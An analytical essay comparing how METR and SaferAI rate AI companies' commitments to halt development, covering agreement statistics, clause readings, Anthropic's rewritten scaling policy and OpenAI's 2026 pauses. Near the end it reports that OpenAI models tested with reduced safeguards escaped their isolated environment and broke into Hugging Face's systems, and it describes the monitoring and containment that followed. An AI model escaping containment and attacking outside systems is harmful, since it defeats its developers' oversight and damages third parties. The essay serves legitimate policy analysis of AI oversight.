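The two assessments agree on six of twelve policies. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this.

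Suppose METR had distributed its eight Yes entries at random, and SaferAI its four high scores. The chance that a given company received both would be 8/12 × 4/12, or about 22 percent. The chance that it received neither would be 4/12 × 8/12, also about 22 percent. The two would therefore agree on about 44 percent of the companies by luck alone. Kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most there could have been:

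(50% − 44.4%) ÷ (100% − 44.4%) = 0.1

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is 0.1, so METR's entry for a policy is almost useless for predicting whether SaferAI will score that policy at least 50%.

The cut-off partly explains the low figure. METR has eight positive entries and SaferAI only four, so they must disagree on at least four policies. Even if xAI's high score had gone to a company with a development entry, kappa would have been only 0.4.

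The next table gives the number of policies on which the two agree, with kappa in brackets, for other cut-offs and for METR's other entry.

| METR's entry | SaferAI: 10% or more | SaferAI: 25% or more | SaferAI: 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting development | 9 (0.31) | 9 (0.40) | 6 (0.10) |
| Halting deployment | 10 (0.43) | 8 (0.11) | 7 (0.29) |
| Either | 12 (1.00) | 10 (0.43) | 5 (0.09) |

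METR and SaferAI agree on all twelve companies about whether the policy provides for any kind of halt. That agreement was easy to reach, because Cohere is the only company without a halt provision. They disagree about which kind of halt a policy provides for and how strong it is.

Kappa is also sensitive to changes in one or two scores. The appendix of SaferAI's study still lists OpenAI at 25% and Meta at 75%. With those figures, kappa for halting development at the 50% cut-off falls from 0.1 to zero. If we use METR's entries from March 2025, when METR had not yet credited NVIDIA with a development halt, kappa rises to 0.21. With only twelve policies, the exact value means little, but neither change brings SaferAI and METR close to agreement.

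SaferAI's scores have moved by more than one step in at least one case. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, a grading sheet for its AI Safety Index, lists scores for five companies on the same criterion, apparently from SaferAI. One score is 90%, and the neighbouring rows suggest it is Meta's. If so, Meta's clause has received 90%, 75% and 50%, although METR recorded no revision of Meta's policy during that time. That spread would be larger than the difference between SaferAI's and METR's assessments of most companies.

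### Whether a mention is a commitment

NVIDIA writes that it has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". The phrase mentions a halt but neither of the conditions in METR's definition, which are a capability of concern and a missing safeguard. METR finds no capability thresholds elsewhere in the policy. NVIDIA also says only that it can pause, not that it will. METR left NVIDIA off the list in March 2025 and added it in December, but the earlier decision fits METR's definition better.

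Other parts of NVIDIA's policy make it more plausible that the company could pause in practice. NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans, which can help it carry out a pause more quickly. Stelling and colleagues give it 75% for procedures of this kind, the highest score of the twelve. The policy also mentions risk management teams with the authority to intervene, though it doesn't define their roles. But because NVIDIA has not said when a pause is necessary, outsiders could never show that it failed to pause when it should have.

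Google DeepMind has both of METR's entries but scores only 10% from SaferAI, the widest gap between the two assessments. Its framework only gives examples of when the company may consider a risk acceptable, such as when its security matches its competitors'.

A list of examples doesn't commit Google DeepMind to stopping, because matching its competitors' security is only one sufficient reason to continue and the company hasn't ruled out others. If its security fell behind, it could find a different reason to consider the risk acceptable and carry on without contradicting its framework. A reader can infer that it would halt if it found no such reason, since otherwise there would be little point in asking whether the risk was acceptable. But Google DeepMind decides whether this implied halt ever applies.

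Google DeepMind's framework scores well with SaferAI on the parts that come before a halt. It has the highest score of the twelve for explaining how its safeguards match its danger thresholds (50%) and for its security thresholds overall (63%). But even there it uses soft language. In a passage quoted by Stelling and colleagues, it explains why the theft of a very capable model would be dangerous and concludes that much stronger security "is therefore recommended". A company can fail to follow its own recommendation without breaking a rule that would require it to stop.

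Much of the disagreement about both companies arises because METR records whether a policy provides for a halt, while SaferAI grades how strong that provision is. Both can be right. But the assessments also conflict, because METR defines its entries as commitments, and a mechanism that a company may use, or a halt that a reader has to infer, is not much of a commitment. SaferAI's low scores describe the text of these two policies better than METR's entries do.

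### xAI's shutdown clause

xAI is the only company with a high score from SaferAI and no development entry from METR. It writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Shutting down a system prevents people from using it, but xAI does not add that it would stop training the next one. METR's Yes for deployment and No for development therefore fit the text.

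SaferAI's score is compatible with this, because its checklist also gives credit for halting deployment, although the heading is about development. METR and SaferAI agree about what xAI has written.

xAI's clause may not deserve the 50% that Stelling and colleagues give it, which is twice Amazon's score. They call the clause heavily hedged, and they mark Amazon down partly for not promising to stop development, which xAI doesn't promise either.

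The rest of xAI's policy does little to justify a generous score. METR quotes its introduction, in which the company describes measures and procedures that it "may utilize". A grader could cite xAI's numerical limit on answers to restricted queries as something firmer, but Stelling and colleagues do not mention it when they explain the score. By their own standard, 25% would be easier to defend, and lowering the score to 25% would raise kappa from 0.1 to 0.29.

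### Magic's missing tests

Magic promises to halt development if its models pass 50 percent on LiveCodeBench before it has developed adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, and to resume when the tests are ready. The LiveCodeBench threshold is among the easiest conditions to check in any of the twelve policies, because the benchmark is public and anyone with access to the model could repeat the measurement. Magic itself judges whether its tests are adequate.

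Magic's clause calls for a halt when tests are missing, whereas METR and SaferAI both ask about missing safeguards. If the tests were ready and the model turned out to be dangerous, a company that had promised to halt over missing safeguards would have to stop, but Magic would no longer have a reason to halt under this clause.

METR interprets its definition broadly enough to give Magic an entry for development. It also quotes Magic's commitment to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities "prior to deploying frontier coding models". Read as broadly, this would be a promise not to release such a model until the tests exist, yet METR gives Magic no entry for deployment. METR should count both passages or neither. If it counted both, the deployment label in the table would also change, from absent to conditional.

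SaferAI's score of 25% is reasonable for a clause that makes a clear promise about a different problem. The score conflicts with METR's entry only if a good set of tests cannot count as "appropriate mitigations", and METR's definition does not specify whether it can.

### Why Microsoft and G42 score only 25%

Microsoft and G42 word their commitments more strongly than most. Both promise to stop development and hold back deployment if their protections fall short. This appears to satisfy the first item on SaferAI's checklist, a commitment to pause until the controls are sufficient.

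The other two items require processes for pausing in time and for withdrawing a deployed model. Microsoft and G42 may have lost credit on these, but so may OpenAI, which scores 50% without addressing withdrawal.

Some of SaferAI's other scores suggest a better explanation. The table compares Microsoft and G42 with the three companies that score 50% and also have a development entry from METR.

| SaferAI's criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | G42 | Microsoft |
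|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on halting | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Danger thresholds, in words | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Security thresholds, in words | 50% | 10% | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| Thresholds for safeguards against misuse, in words | 50% | 75% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Emergency procedures | 50% | 25% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

For these five companies, the score for halting is the same as the score for describing danger thresholds in words. The other rows show no such pattern. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta with several levels of danger, each requiring a different response. Microsoft also has levels, but in a passage METR quotes, it says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility". G42's biology threshold applies when a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats", which might describe any model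 that can explain a textbook. Microsoft and G42 therefore probably lost points because it is unclear when their strong promises would take effect.

This evidence is only suggestive, and xAI doesn't fit the pattern, scoring 25% for its danger thresholds but 50% for halting. If the explanation is right, SaferAI has counted the same weakness under both thresholds and halting. There is a good argument for doing so, because a promise to stop means little if nobody can tell when it applies. By that reasoning, though, Meta should arguably have lost more points for a trigger that depends on whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack.

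Microsoft's 25% is the easier of the two to accept. The company has said very little about how effective its safeguards against misuse must be, so outsiders can't tell what "sufficiently mitigate" would require. Microsoft also scores zero for emergency procedures.

G42's case is stronger than its score suggests. G42 describes the security a dangerous model needs more clearly than any other company does, and its duty to pause applies when it can't provide that security. Stelling and colleagues also note that G42 commits to annual external audits of whether it has followed its framework. An auditor could check whether the company had paused when its security fell short, which is more outside scrutiny than most halt clauses receive. However, G42 has not defined its deployment safeguards for its highest level of danger, so part of its commitment is still unspecified.

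These two scores reflect a disagreement about how much a vague trigger should count against a strong promise. Raising both to 50% would increase the number of agreements with METR from six to eight, and kappa from 0.1 to 0.33.

### OpenAI's halt and the rest of its policy

OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is strong when read alone. But according to Stelling and colleagues, the policy also says that OpenAI's leadership "is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". Leaders can also make decisions without involving the internal Safety Advisory Group. It isn't obvious whether this power extends to the halt. On one reading, the halt is a fixed rule, and leaders decide only whether to accept the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. On the other, "all final decisions" includes the decision to halt, and leaders could let development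 continue by accepting the risk. If OpenAI relied on the second reading, an outsider couldn't confidently accuse it of breaking its policy.

Neither METR's entry nor SaferAI's halting score addresses this question. Under governance, SaferAI considers the leadership's power, which might provide a way around the halt, and the board's power to reverse a decision. Someone who looks up only the halting score won't learn about either power.

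The condition for resuming also looks stricter when read with the rest of the policy. The halt clause only requires OpenAI to have *specified* adequate safeguards, which a written description could satisfy. But METR quotes another passage that requires safeguards to minimise the risks of a Critical model during development, so OpenAI would also have to put them into effect.

The trigger also varies by type of risk. For AI self-improvement, one way to reach the Critical level is for a model to help produce a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI would have to sustain that pace for several months. This is easier to measure than most capability thresholds, but only OpenAI has the data. The clause would also take effect only after several months of very rapid progress.

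METR and SaferAI both credit OpenAI's halt clause, so their assessments do not contradict each other. The reasons for doubting the clause are mostly in other parts of the policy, and the table labels it "conditional" because of those parts.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Stelling and colleagues score Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch scored Meta at 5% and Google DeepMind at 21% in July 2025.

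Meta's narrow lead in SaferAI's ranking depends on its halt clause. It scores 40 points more than Google DeepMind on the halting criterion, which makes up 3.25% of the total:

40 × 3.25% = 1.3 points

That is more than the one-point difference between the companies' total scores. Stelling and colleagues attribute the result more generally to Meta's more explicit commitments to modeling risks and monitoring its models after release, and to Google DeepMind's reliance on discretionary phrasing.

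Google DeepMind's lead on AI Lab Watch came mostly from its conduct. The risk assessment category, which includes testing models for dangerous capabilities, accounted for 7.6 points of the 16-point difference (27% × (29 − 1)), and safety research for another 3.9 (14% × (56 − 28)). The Future of Life Institute, which also considers conduct, placed Google DeepMind in its top three in Winter 2025, well ahead of Meta.

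These rankings measure different things, so both can be right, and judging whether Meta would stop requires both. Google DeepMind can test its models more thoroughly than Meta yet avoid a clear promise to stop, which Meta comes closer to making. Meta's commitment to stop development applies if it has assessed a model as reaching the critical threshold. But Meta scores 1% for risk assessment on AI Lab Watch, and if it tests its models as little as that score suggests, a dangerous model might never trigger the commitment.

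SaferAI's own ratings show a similar reversal. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in October 2024, and that Meta had overtaken it by July 2025. Semafor describes the two rounds as the same analysis, but by the second SaferAI had narrowed its scoring to the safety policy alone. That change would favour a company like Meta, whose policy is stronger than its record on testing and research. Meta's policy was also new, and METR first included it in its survey in March 2025. Meta may have risen because the scoring narrowed, because it had published a better policy, or both.

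## How the assessments treat rewritten and weakened halt clauses

Meta's scores changed while its policy stayed the same. A company can also rewrite its halt clause and keep the same entry in METR's table, or nearly the same total score from SaferAI.

Outside analysts track rewritten clauses in different ways. METR records a rewrite only if it adds or removes a clause, and only in the next edition of its survey. SaferAI has to score the new text against its 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues see an advantage in numerical scores because a baseline lets outsiders follow whether a company improves or regresses. The comparison works only if the graders apply the criteria as they did before. The Future of Life Institute gives new grades about twice a year, and in Summer 2026 it kept 35 indicators from the previous edition so that readers could compare the two. Commitment trackers can put the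 old and new texts side by side, which takes the most reading but shows exactly what the company has deleted.

SaferAI's study found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. If a company publishes no change log, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change reflects new knowledge or lower standards. Stelling and colleagues argue that a stated risk tolerance would help. Suppose a company states that it accepts a 1 percent chance per year of a major disaster, and later relaxes its rule on jailbreaks. Readers can ask whether the new rule still keeps the risk below 1 percent. A company that never stated a tolerance can always claim that the old rule was stricter than necessary.

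Anthropic's policy is the best case for studying this, because the company keeps its old versions online and has explained its changes at length.

### How Anthropic loosened its commitment before 2026

Anthropic weakened its halt commitment several times without changing the promise to pause. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, allowed it to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. GovAI points out that the second version, a year later, had a much wider exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

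In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it developed models at the current one, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Two months later it put its ASL-3 protections into effect. A promise to stop if it could not meet ASL-4, the next level up, therefore depended on a standard that was still largely undefined.

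Anthropic made another change that May, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who have access to the systems that process model weights, or can request it. Anthropic called the revision minor, arguing that so few employees could steal the weights that they hardly affected the risk. But under this policy a pause in training would end once ASL-3 security was in place and sufficient for the model, so lowering that standard also made a pause easier to end or avoid. METR's coding doesn't capture this change because it records only whether a commitment is present.

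### What version 3.0 removed and what remains

By February 2026, the pause clause in version 2.2 had little remaining effect, because it applied to models that needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic already had that security.

The commitment that still mattered applied to the next level. In the opening of Version 2.2, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. It expected that a model able to dramatically speed up AI research would need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from state-level attackers. The policy implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not provide that security.

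Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains the opening commitment. Protection against state-level attackers is now one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, or equally strong ones, regardless of what other companies do. GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep those protections.

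An appendix on competitors still contains a promise to halt. The table compares this promise with the old clause across the six parts of a halt commitment.

| Part | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model needs ASL-3 security that Anthropic lacks, and a model in training is at least as capable | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and either has a clear lead or has only careful competitors |
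| Action | Pause training | Delay development and deployment |
| Verb | "will" | "will" |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors do |
| Condition for resuming | ASL-3 security is in place and sufficient for the model | Anthropic can argue strongly that the risk is contained, has lost its lead, or has matched its competitors' safety |
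| Exceptions | Anthropic may lower the required safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them | None needed, because the trigger already depends on competitors |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body that shares in the oversight of the company.

Under the new trigger, if Anthropic builds a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will do so soon, it must delay until it can argue strongly that the model won't cause a catastrophe. The duty also ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. If rivals are close behind and all of them can make such an argument about their own models, Anthropic must delay until its protections are as good as theirs. This requires strong evidence about all its close competitors, so Anthropic has no duty to delay if even one of them is careless or if it lacks information about them.

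The definition of "highly capable" narrows the trigger further. For now, Anthropic applies it to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A model that could help experts design a new pathogen, but could not speed up AI research that much, would not trigger the commitment to delay.

The governance section of version 3.0 also omits the old promise to develop and rehearse procedures for pausing training. That promise would have applied before any model reached a threshold.

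Anthropic published three more versions by the end of May 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the appendix on competitors. It also clarifies that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this gives outsiders no new commitment to hold it to. In version 3.2, the company allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic now publishes these reports every three to six months and must explain in them why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

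### How the change would look in each assessment

METR would probably still credit Anthropic with commitments to halt both development and deployment. The appendix says Anthropic "will" delay both if there is a dangerous capability and a missing safeguard, and METR's definition does not rule out a trigger that depends on competitors. Labeling commitments "firm", "conditional" or "absent" would not show the change either, since Anthropic's commitment was conditional both before and after the rewrite.

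Anthropic now promises to pause only in particular competitive situations. This change would presumably lower Anthropic's 50% score on SaferAI's halting criterion, though its total score would barely change. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose after the change.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at GovAI described the change best in their comparison of the texts. They noted, for instance, that Anthropic had reversed its starting point. It used to start with strong safeguards for future models and reserve the right to lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same behaviour if most competitors were careless, but under the old one Anthropic would have had to announce that it was lowering its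 safeguards.

### Anthropic's reasons

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it said it had rewritten the policy partly because its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that the risk is high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models appear before such studies are finished.

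The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report in which the research institute RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

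Anthropic says in its policy that if a careful company stops alone, the world may end up less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then determine how fast AI advances.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that Anthropic's old commitment distorted the company's assessment of its own models. This argument matters for anyone who rewards strict commitments. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new policy, though he wrote the post in a personal capacity.

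Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. The next thresholds implied a need for protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by slowing it about as much. Assessors therefore knew that one possible finding could be extremely damaging to the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic gave in to it.

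Some evidence suggests that the judgements were becoming difficult. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, the company would only have had to write a detailed safety argument, because the required security was already in place. The same kind of judgement about the higher threshold could have forced the company to stop work.

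Karnofsky also considered whether Anthropic could have kept the old promise until it had to use the exception. He thought that would send a worse message, because other companies would learn that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also didn't believe that such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly by itself. He wrote that a unilateral pause might still be right in some circumstances, but he had little confidence that anyone could specify them in advance.

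### The critics' replies

Karnofsky's account of the pressure on a company to misjudge its own models is credible, partly because it does not flatter his employer. But Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and let outside evaluators decide whether its models had crossed the thresholds. Karnofsky supports outside review but considers it experimental. Suitable reviewers are hard to find, and a company would have little recourse against an unreasonable one.

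The new policy may also shift the pressure to how Anthropic assesses its competitors. Anthropic must now delay if it has clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful. It therefore has a commercial reason not to find that evidence, and it knows much less about its competitors' models than about its own.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They argue that under the old policy, Anthropic would have attracted public scrutiny, and perhaps regulators, by releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and that a pause would have credibly signaled real danger. They do not expect the same reaction to a risk report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is unacceptably high and releases the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. They think Anthropic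 should campaign harder for regulation if it believes that only collective action can solve the problem.

The analysts' overall view became more positive on closer reading. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception had always made the promise conditional. They also valued the risk reports because these cover some models that a company uses only internally.

The sharpest objections came from people who had believed the promise. A critic who commented on Karnofsky's post reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic had also warned that Anthropic could not protect its models from state-backed hackers and would eventually change the requirement, and recalled that employees had dismissed the warning. Karnofsky accepts part of the criticism. He wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression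 of a unilateral commitment, and writes that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

The written exception is a good defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its policy, because it was there all along. It is a weaker defence against the charge that Anthropic misled people, because a company that hears outsiders describe its promise as binding, and benefits from their trust, can be expected to correct them. An assessor who reads only the policy cannot mark a company down for failing to do so.

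### When each company measures itself against the other

Anthropic's old exception was a marginal-risk clause. An invented example shows why such clauses worry some assessors.

Kestrel and Linden both promise that at most 1 in 100 attempts to trick their models into giving weapons advice will succeed. Each policy lets the company relax this limit if its model is at most slightly worse than its competitor's. Both companies interpret "slightly" as one more success per 100 attempts.

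Kestrel's filter annoys customers, so the company relaxes its limit to 2 in 100. Linden compares itself with Kestrel and moves to 3, and Kestrel then moves to 4. After ten steps, Kestrel's limit is 10 in 100 and Linden's is 11. Neither company has broken its policy, and each could truthfully report at every step that its model added little to the existing danger. Yet an attacker is now about ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt.

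This is the collective weakening that Stelling and colleagues warn about. A fixed upper limit would prevent it.

The exception in version 2.2 was stricter than Kestrel's. Anthropic could use it only if a competitor lacked equivalent safeguards and therefore posed a serious risk to the world. If Kestrel and Linden had both adopted that wording and kept their original limits, neither would have had grounds to relax them first. But the exception also covered a competitor that was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without protection. Kestrel could have relaxed its limits because it expected Linden to do so, and Linden could then have cited Kestrel's decision as its own reason, so that each decision would have made the other company's forecast look correct.

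There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If Linden's model already gives weapons advice to anyone who asks, attackers will use it, and Kestrel's strict filter will mainly drive away customers. Kestrel may then earn less money for safety research and have less influence on regulation. The argument is strongest when the two models have the same abilities and attackers can easily switch between them. It is much weaker if Kestrel's model is better or Linden might still withdraw its own.

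METR, too, thought early on that policies needed some flexibility. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. According to the passage Karnofsky quotes, a company might continue if others were rushing ahead, but only after exhausting other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

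Few companies would want to make that admission, so METR's conditions discourage casual use. Karnofsky now thinks the language was too strong. He expects a long period in which a company cannot show whether its models are safe or dangerous, and declaring an emergency would look like a false alarm.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires less dramatic disclosure. If Anthropic judges that the risk from the industry's models is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, its risk report must describe that comparison, the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to encourage regulation, so readers could see that it was relying on marginal risk. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Apart from the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, however, the policy sets almost no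 limit on how far Anthropic's safeguards could fall short of its own recommendations.

### Did four companies retreat?

The broadest claim about weakened commitments comes from the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, with some citing conditions that depended on competitors. The index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute did not quote the old and new clauses in this finding, and the evidence for it differs between the companies.

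The claim is clearly right about Anthropic. It also fits Google DeepMind. The company's 2024 framework named a hold on development or deployment as one possible response, but in the later text that SaferAI scored, readers have to infer that the company would ever stop.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Its framework, last rewritten in April 2025, still requires a halt to development at the Critical level. Reviewers already had that text in Winter 2025, when their main findings did not include pausing. METR found a halt clause both before and after the rewrite.

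The reviewers may have been thinking of that rewrite, of the marginal-risk clause that SaferAI criticises, or of OpenAI's statements in 2026 that it would support a pause if other leading companies agreed to one. Those statements show what OpenAI wants from its competitors, but they do not amend its own rule. If the judgement rests mainly on these statements, "weakened" is too strong a description of the policy.

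The charge against Meta is the hardest to confirm. Meta has published a more detailed framework since METR's last survey, but the index's grading sheet leaves out whether the company still has to stop development at the Critical level.

The institute's recommendations follow the same pattern. It asks Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments" and Google DeepMind its "backsliding". Its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta concern other matters, such as measurable thresholds, audits and the power of OpenAI's leadership to overrule its safety advisers. The evidence supports the finding well for only two of the four companies, though Axios reported it as if it applied equally to all of them.

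### Should an explained retreat cost less?

An assessor has to decide whether a company that deletes a promise to pause and publishes its reasons deserves the same mark as one that deletes the same promise by quietly replacing the document on its website.

Williams and Freund give the best argument for leniency. They think Anthropic had three options if it could not provide the safeguards it had promised. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and later use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures. They prefer the third option because a promise that a company won't keep gives outsiders false confidence.

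Karnofsky wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a commitment. He writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected later changes to seem dishonourable. If an assessor penalised every weakened commitment, other companies might likewise promise less from the start. That would lower their scores but might make their promises more believable.

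On the other side, explaining why a company removed a protection does not restore it. Neither company has promised to stop if a dangerous model appears next year, so the public is no safer with the one that published its reasons. An assessor who gave that company a higher mark for its halt commitment would be rewarding its honesty, since its commitment is no stricter than the other company's.

Two separate marks would avoid this. The first would grade both companies' current commitments by the same standard. The second would grade how the company handled the change, based on whether it said plainly what it was deleting, gave reasons, allowed time for objections and made the change before a model came close to the trigger.

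Anthropic would get a mixed result on the second mark. It gave its reasons at length, but its announcement of version 3.0 never uses the word "pause". Karnofsky, in a personal post, describes the move away from implied commitments to pause as the biggest change. Anthropic's list of versions includes marked-up comparisons for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which changed the most. In its change log, Anthropic calls 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers elsewhere for the details.

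Anthropic also published version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Version 2.2 had promised publication before any change took effect, but the new wording allows publication on the same day. Two months' notice, for example, would have let employees, customers and regulators respond while the old promise was still in force.

The timing was better in one respect, because Anthropic acted before declaring that any model required the higher safeguards and so did not cancel a pause that was already due. But its leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and the company was already struggling to rule out that they had crossed a lower one. Companies are most likely to conclude that a promise is unreasonable when they will soon have to keep it, so an assessor should check whether the reasons for changing it were already known when the company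 made it. Some of the reasons were known in this case. In 2023, METR described the problem of careless competitors, and Karnofsky doubted that companies could soon secure their models against state attackers.

A good explanation should still earn some credit, because it lets outsiders predict what the company will do next. But explanations are easy to write, and if one were enough to cancel the penalty for dropping a promise, every company that wanted to drop a promise would write one.

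## Whether the ratings tell us what companies do: the pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a model, GPT-6 Astra, that it eventually placed at the level where its policy requires a halt. Outsiders could therefore compare a halt clause with what the company did. Anthropic also paused some training that summer, a few months after dropping its unilateral promise to pause.

The clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified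 safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. METR credited this promise, and SaferAI scored it at 50%.

OpenAI had not written such a standard when it published the framework in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 blog post, pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

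### The dispute over the July model

The clause first came up over an incident that did not involve Astra. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released.

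In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quoted several people who thought OpenAI's models had already crossed the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards before it went any further. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, because they had worked independently for a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he also saw room for dispute, because the threshold mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough.

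Johnson's doubt affects only the first condition. Under the second, the argument would be about whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was new. The critics had a reasonable case but no way to make OpenAI answer it, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. In September it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it had evidently not placed the July model at that level.

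### What OpenAI paused and what continued

OpenAI described its pauses in three 2026 posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*. Most of the pauses concern reinforcement learning (RL), training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What continued or resumed |
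|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Frontier models running in research clusters with code execution or internet tools; two weeks of RL training on the latest models meant for release | Code execution in a more limited form, then other work case by case |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Work on Astra that did |
| 18 August | The largest planned RL run, and many Astra workloads | Smaller training runs and tests |
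| 28 August | Some small experimental runs | The large RL run |
| 1 September | The same small runs | OpenAI names Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Most of Astra's advanced hacking abilities, for ordinary users | Release begins |

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. In August it divided the work by whether its environment was secure enough, and moved safety and alignment research into the secure environments first. The company's framework requires a halt until safeguards are specified. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a weaker response, that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, and described this as what the framework required.

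The pauses were still expensive. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had caused great cost and delay. Its new monitoring system alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. If the system flagged a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

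Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In her view, pacing development means giving a company as much time as it needs to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios added that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

### Did OpenAI follow its clause?

The answer depends on when Astra reached the Critical level and when OpenAI had specified the standard for it. Neither date is clear.

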